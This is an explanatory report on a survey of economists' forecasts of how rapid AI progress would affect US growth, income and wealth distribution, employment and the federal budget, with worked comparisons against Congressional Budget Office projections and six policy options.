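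A long record of steady growth is a poor guide to the future when the conditions that kept growth steady no longer hold. A forecaster in 1750 who extrapolated from many centuries of almost no growth in output per person would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Through electrification and computing, people still did the work that machines couldn't, and research could expand only as fast as societies could train researchers. Growth theory treats both constraints as explanations for steady growth. The rapid scenario largely removes them because its robots and automated researchers can do much of that work, which has not been true of any economy in the past 150 years.

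Other parts of the historical record may still apply, such as the long delay before factories reorganised around electricity. An economist who cites that delay is arguing that similar bottlenecks could slow growth again, and others can check whether they would exist in the scenario. It is a weaker argument to say only that no rich country has ever grown by 10% a year, since none has had the robots the scenario assumes.

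The historical rate deserves less weight in the rapid-scenario forecast than in the unconditional one, which mostly covers worlds where AI resembles earlier technologies. Readers can't tell from a forecast of 3.5% whether an economist mistakenly gave the historical rate the same weight in both, because someone who reconsidered the record and still expected slow adoption could choose the same number.

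### Forecasts of AI that were too low

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress by a wide margin. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

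| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
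| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's explanation for these misses describes something like anchoring. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose numbers about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. As with productivity in the 1990s, giving the old trend some weight was reasonable when the evidence was thin, but it produced forecasts that were too low.

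*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that described extremely fast progress towards superhuman AI, erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

These misses are mainly evidence about how likely rapid AI progress is, and they suggest that the economists' average probability of 14% for the rapid scenario may have been too low. But that probability isn't part of the growth response, and a forecaster who is badly wrong about when AI will master mathematics can still be right about how such AI would affect GDP.

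Forecasters have so far done better on GDP. Todd writes that most of them expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and that none have appeared. This is only weak support for modest growth forecasts, because AI is still small compared with the economy. AI revenue of $100 billion a year equals about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

The forecast of AI use at work is the most relevant to growth because it concerns adoption. The outcome of 5.7% was more than 40% above what most forecasters expected. If economists have underestimated adoption under the rapid scenario by a similar proportion, people will use AI for about 34% of work hours at the start of 2030 instead of 24%, and growth will probably be higher than they forecast. But one early miss on a small number is weak evidence, and adoption could still slow once the easiest uses run out.

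## What the answers tell policymakers

A government preparing for AI has to consider who would receive the extra income as well as how much there would be. By the standards of recent history, economists expected rapid AI progress to change the distribution of income and wealth more than the growth rate. They forecast that the richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share the richest tenth last held in 1939. They forecast growth of 3.5% a year for the late 2040s, a rate that was normal as recently as the 1990s.

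The same people made both sets of forecasts in the same questionnaire, so bottlenecks, premise resistance and anchoring could have affected both sets. Each explanation gives policymakers a different reason to trust or adjust the forecasts.

### Who would receive the gains

The table gives the economists' medians. Labour's share of income, measured only for the nonfarm business sector, was 55.5% in 2025, and the richest tenth owned 71.2% of wealth in 2023.

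| | Unconditional, 2030 | Rapid, 2030 | Unconditional, 2050 | Rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Richest tenth's share of wealth | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment, ages 20–24 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Average life satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

A five-point fall in labour's share can't be compared directly with one extra point of growth, because the growth repeats every year. Based on the median answers, GDP in 2050 is 25% larger under the rapid scenario than in the unconditional forecast. If labour's share of the whole economy were 45% instead of 50%, total labour income would be 13% higher, since 1.25 × 0.45 ÷ 0.50 ≈ 1.13. All other income would be 38% higher. Owners of capital would therefore receive about three-quarters of the extra output.

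The wealth forecasts are even more lopsided. The economists expected the bottom nine-tenths of households to own 20% of all wealth under rapid progress and 25% without it. If total wealth were also 25% larger under rapid progress, those households would own the same amount either way (20% of 125 and 25% of 100 are both 25), and the richest tenth would get all of the extra wealth. This assumes that wealth grows in line with GDP, which Karger and colleagues didn't ask about. The economists did expect the middle household's income to be about 7% higher in 2050 under rapid progress, so they weren't predicting that most people would gain nothing.

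The economists expected most of the lost work to appear as lower labour-force participation. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the 6% unemployment rate, which looks mild next to the 10–20% within five years that Amodei has warned of, leaves out most of the lost work. AI experts expected a harder transition, with unemployment at 8% and labour's share at 40% in 2050. Superforecasters expected rapid progress to raise the richest tenth's share of wealth only from 74.5% to 75%.

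### Six policies

Karger and colleagues described six policies and asked how each, adopted on its own, would change growth and labour force participation. The table shows the economists' median forecasts for 2030, in percentage points. The last column shows the share who said the government should adopt the policy with at most minor changes.

| Policy | Growth, unconditional | Growth, rapid | Participation, unconditional | Participation, rapid | Economists in favour |
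|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for two years for displaced workers | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 71.8% |
| Unemployment insurance: 75% of former pay for up to 18 months after automation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.3% |
| Universal basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 37.4% |
| "Manhattan Project for AI": 0.4% of GDP a year for research and infrastructure | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | 55.8% or 34.6% |
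| Compute tax: $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy AI users of electricity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30.5% |
| Job guarantee: a federal job at $15 an hour or more | 0 | 0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | 13.7% |

The paper's text gives economists' support for the AI project as 55.8%, but its chart appears to show 55.8% for the AI experts and 34.6% for the economists.

The economists' support for a policy had little to do with the effects they forecast. They expected the job guarantee to bring the most people into the labour force, yet 56.8% opposed it, according to Karger and colleagues' summary. Most favoured better unemployment insurance, even though their median forecast was that it would not change growth or participation. This is reasonable because insurance can protect people who lose their jobs without making the economy larger. The public differed most from the economists on the job guarantee, which 57.1% of the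 public supported, although the two groups' forecasts for growth and participation were close.

The support figures don't measure which policies economists would want in the rapid scenario, because the researchers asked about support only once, without specifying a scenario. Most economists were probably picturing the slow or moderate progress they considered more likely, with unemployment of about 5%. Someone who opposes a federal job guarantee under those conditions might favour one if AI could outdo every bookkeeper and programmer.

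In written answers, several economists doubted that labour-market policies could keep up with rapid automation, and some respondents thought a basic income would become inevitable. The doubts about labour-market policies fit poorly with the median forecast, in which the effect of retraining doubles under rapid progress.

Retraining can work only if there are jobs to retrain for and the new skills stay useful. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, report that American retraining programmes have had mixed results. The best results came from courses tied to industries that were hiring locally. One study of workers displaced by trade found that the gain in annual earnings from retraining faded within ten years, possibly because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. Under the rapid scenario, skills could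 lose their value much sooner.

### How each explanation changes the use of the forecasts

If the economists forecast modest growth because they expect bottlenecks, their median forecast is informative and policymakers can target the bottlenecks. A government could approve power stations faster or settle who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake. The six policies include little of this. The AI project comes closest, but it would spend about $120 billion a year, far less than the $448 billion that five large technology companies invested in 2025. The economists also forecast a smaller effect from the project under rapid progress than without it, which makes sense if the main shortage by then is of firms ready to use AI rather than of AI itself.

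Removing a bottleneck isn't always an improvement. A rule that a doctor must approve a treatment slows AI adoption, but it may also prevent deaths. Faster adoption would also bring job losses sooner, along with the growth, so a government that speeds up permits may need its unemployment system ready earlier.

If the economists resisted the premise of rapid AI progress, their forecasts of 3.3% growth and 6% unemployment would describe something between the moderate and rapid scenarios. Policymakers could still use those figures to prepare for that milder world, which the economists considered more likely, but they would have no usable forecast for the rapid scenario, in which robots can do most physical work. If they treated the survey's figures as one, they would probably underestimate both growth and the number of people out of work.

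With anchoring, the growth median is too low, and the intervals may be too narrow because the low and high figures were pulled towards the same historical value. The pull could affect distribution too. If economists gave the 2025 labour share a weight of 30%, the size of the bias found in monthly economic forecasts, their unbiased expectation for 2050 under rapid progress would be

(45 − 0.3 × 55.5) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 40.5%,

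close to the AI experts' forecast. The same correction moves the low end of the typical economist's interval for participation in 2050 from 45.5% to about 38%.

### What the budget office assumes about AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the projections that Congress uses. CBO (2026) projects that federal debt held by the public will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, and that the annual deficit will grow from $1.9 trillion to $3.1 trillion. In these projections, wider use of generative AI speeds up productivity growth, while an ageing population holds back the labour supply.

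*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a CSIS analysis, reports that this was the first CBO baseline to include a productivity adjustment for AI. The adjustment is small. According to Dynan and colleagues, it adds 0.1 percentage points a year to projected TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade, and CBO has not published a figure for later years.

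When told to assume rapid AI progress, the economists raised their TFP growth forecast for 2025–2029 by 0.8 points, eight times the boost CBO included for AI. But CBO was not assuming rapid progress, so it is fairer to compare its forecast with the economists' unconditional forecast of 1.2% TFP growth, which is about 0.4 points above CBO's average for the same years. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that a forecast made now should include a bigger boost from AI than CBO's, but he cautioned that nobody can know.

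The size of the boost also matters for interest rates. Lawder and Cowan report that CBO's small figure weakens one of the Trump administration's arguments for lower rates, which relies on large productivity gains from AI. In CBO's long-run analysis, faster productivity growth raises interest rates by about the same amount, which makes the government's debt more expensive.

### A worked budget example

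CBO (2024) estimated that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than expected, the deficit in 2034 would be up to $71 billion larger. Reversing the sign and scaling up to the economists' 0.8-point response gives

(0.8 ÷ 0.1) × $71 billion ≈ $570 billion

off the annual deficit after ten years. That is less than a fifth of the $3.1 trillion deficit CBO projects for 2036. If anchoring with a weight of 30% had shrunk the response, the unbiased response would be about 1.14 points and the saving about $810 billion.

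The calculation assumes that the effect is proportional, that faster growth helps the budget as much as slower growth hurts it, and that the extra growth lasts for ten years. The economists forecast it for only five years, and then again for the late 2040s. The $71 billion productivity figure is also out of date. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) estimates that four adverse scenarios would each cost between $166 billion and $379 billion over ten years. Both ends are about 17% higher than in the 2024 edition, so the productivity figure has probably risen too.

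A second route gives a similar answer. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 points of TFP growth makes GDP about 5% larger after a decade, so 0.8 points should make it about 8% larger. CBO's figures imply GDP of roughly $46 trillion in 2036 and federal revenue of 17.8% of GDP. The extra revenue would be

0.08 × $46 trillion × 0.178 ≈ $660 billion.

Over thirty years, faster productivity growth would lower debt relative to GDP mostly through spending rather than revenue. CBO projects that debt will reach 175% of GDP by the end of that period. Dynan and colleagues calculate that 0.5 points of extra TFP growth would lower that figure by 39 points. Spending that grows more slowly than the economy accounts for 30 of those points, existing debt becoming smaller relative to GDP (after allowing for higher interest rates) for 7, and higher revenue as a share of GDP for only 2.

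Spending falls relative to GDP partly because Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. But Congress has kept spending outside the largest benefit programmes roughly stable relative to GDP for decades, and it might do so again, which would use up much of the apparent saving. Elmendorf also expects politicians to spend money responding to disruption from AI.

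### When less income goes to workers

CBO (2026) projects almost no change in workers' share of the economy. Wages and salaries slip from 42.3% of GDP in 2025 to 42.1% in 2031–2036, while domestic corporate profits fall from 11.3% to 10.0%. The surveyed economists, by contrast, expected labour's share to fall even without assuming rapid AI progress.

A shift from wages to profits reduces federal revenue because the government taxes labour more heavily than capital. Households pay an average of 20.6% of their income in federal taxes. Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of 15% on the capital income that AI generates. They chose this lower rate partly because the tax rate on new equipment is only about 6% and owners can put off tax on capital gains until they sell.

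These rates can be added to the worked example. If the gap in labour's share between the rapid and unconditional forecasts widens steadily from 2.3 points in 2030 to 5 points in 2050, it is about 3.1 points in 2036. The lost revenue is then

0.031 × (0.206 − 0.15) × $46 trillion ≈ $80 billion,

or about a seventh of the $570 billion gain. If the missing wages would have gone to the highest-earning fifth of households, who pay 25.9% on average, the loss is about $155 billion, more than a quarter of the gain. Both figures are slightly too high, because the survey's labour share covers only the business sector. The loss would fall hardest on Social Security and Medicare, which rely on payroll taxes.

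Faster growth reduces government debt by much less if capital takes all of the gains. In the most disruptive of four scenarios that Dynan and colleagues examined, total factor productivity grows by an extra percentage point a year for thirty years, and the extra income goes only to wealthy owners of capital. Debt ends up lower by 49% of GDP than it otherwise would. If the same income went to both labour and capital within the top fifth, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

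That scenario was meant to illustrate profound change, but it is close to what the median economist expected from rapid AI progress by 2050.

| Change from the baseline | Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario | Economists' rapid scenario, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual TFP growth | +1.0 points | +1.0 points |
| Unemployment | +2 points | +1 point |
| Labour force participation | −4 points | −3.3 points |
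| Share of extra income going to capital | All | About three-quarters |

One column uses CBO's projections as its baseline, while the other uses the economists' unconditional forecasts. Even so, a policymaker who treats the fiscal scenario as the worst case has prepared for roughly the middle of what economists expect if AI progress is rapid.

### Planning on the median or on the range

A budget office has to publish one set of projections, and it should use the unconditional central forecast because economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance. Weighted by that probability, the $570 billion saving is worth about $80 billion. If Congress committed the full amount in advance and AI progress turned out slow, it would have to borrow to cover the shortfall. CSIS warns of this kind of premature optimism in revenue projections.

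Waiting also has some value, because the right response depends on how AI affects the economy, and a government that chose now could easily choose the wrong one. Retraining makes sense if new jobs replace old ones, while a permanent shortage of jobs might call for public employment or higher taxes on capital.

A median can mislead when gains and losses are very uneven, because a small chance of very fast growth barely changes it. Expected revenue depends on the average, so a budget office that relied on medians could miss most of the effect of an unlikely boom.

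Karger and colleagues argue that, because economists are so uncertain about the rapid scenario, "policymakers cannot simply plan for the median outcome". They single out the risk of a large fall in labour force participation. The typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance that participation would be 45.5% or lower in 2050 under rapid progress. Even with today's population, that would mean about 35 million fewer people in the labour force than at the unconditional median of 58.3%.

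The range also includes poor growth even if AI becomes extremely capable. The low end of the typical economist's interval for 2025–2029 is 1.2% under rapid progress, whereas CBO (2026) expects the economy's potential output to grow by 2.1% a year from 2026 to 2030. If growth were near the low end, a government that had counted on AI to pay down its debt would face lower revenue just as more people needed support.

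Planning on the range doesn't require paying for every possible outcome in advance. The economists' combined forecast puts about a 14% chance on participation below 45% in 2050 if progress is rapid. Multiplying by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives

0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 2%.

A precaution that helps only in that case is worth taking if the harm it would prevent is more than fifty times its cost. The true probability of that case is somewhat higher, because AI could also reach that level after 2030.

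Upgrading the computer systems that pay unemployment benefits could well pass this test. Those systems made many errors and paid fraudulent claims during the COVID recession, and better ones would help in any downturn. Paying every adult $1,000 a month starting now would not pass as a precaution, because it would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of current federal revenue. Dynan and colleagues likewise see particular value in policies that work across different scenarios.

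The government can wait for data before making some decisions and still be prepared. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* recommends checking which forecasters' assumptions hold in the real economy, starting with which jobs AI can automate. Policymakers could also track how many work hours AI assists, since economists in the survey expected more than twice as many by 2030 under rapid progress as otherwise. Congress could pass a law now that automatically lengthens unemployment benefits if labor force participation among people aged 25 to 54 falls below a set level. Using that age group would keep ordinary retirement from triggering the extra benefits.
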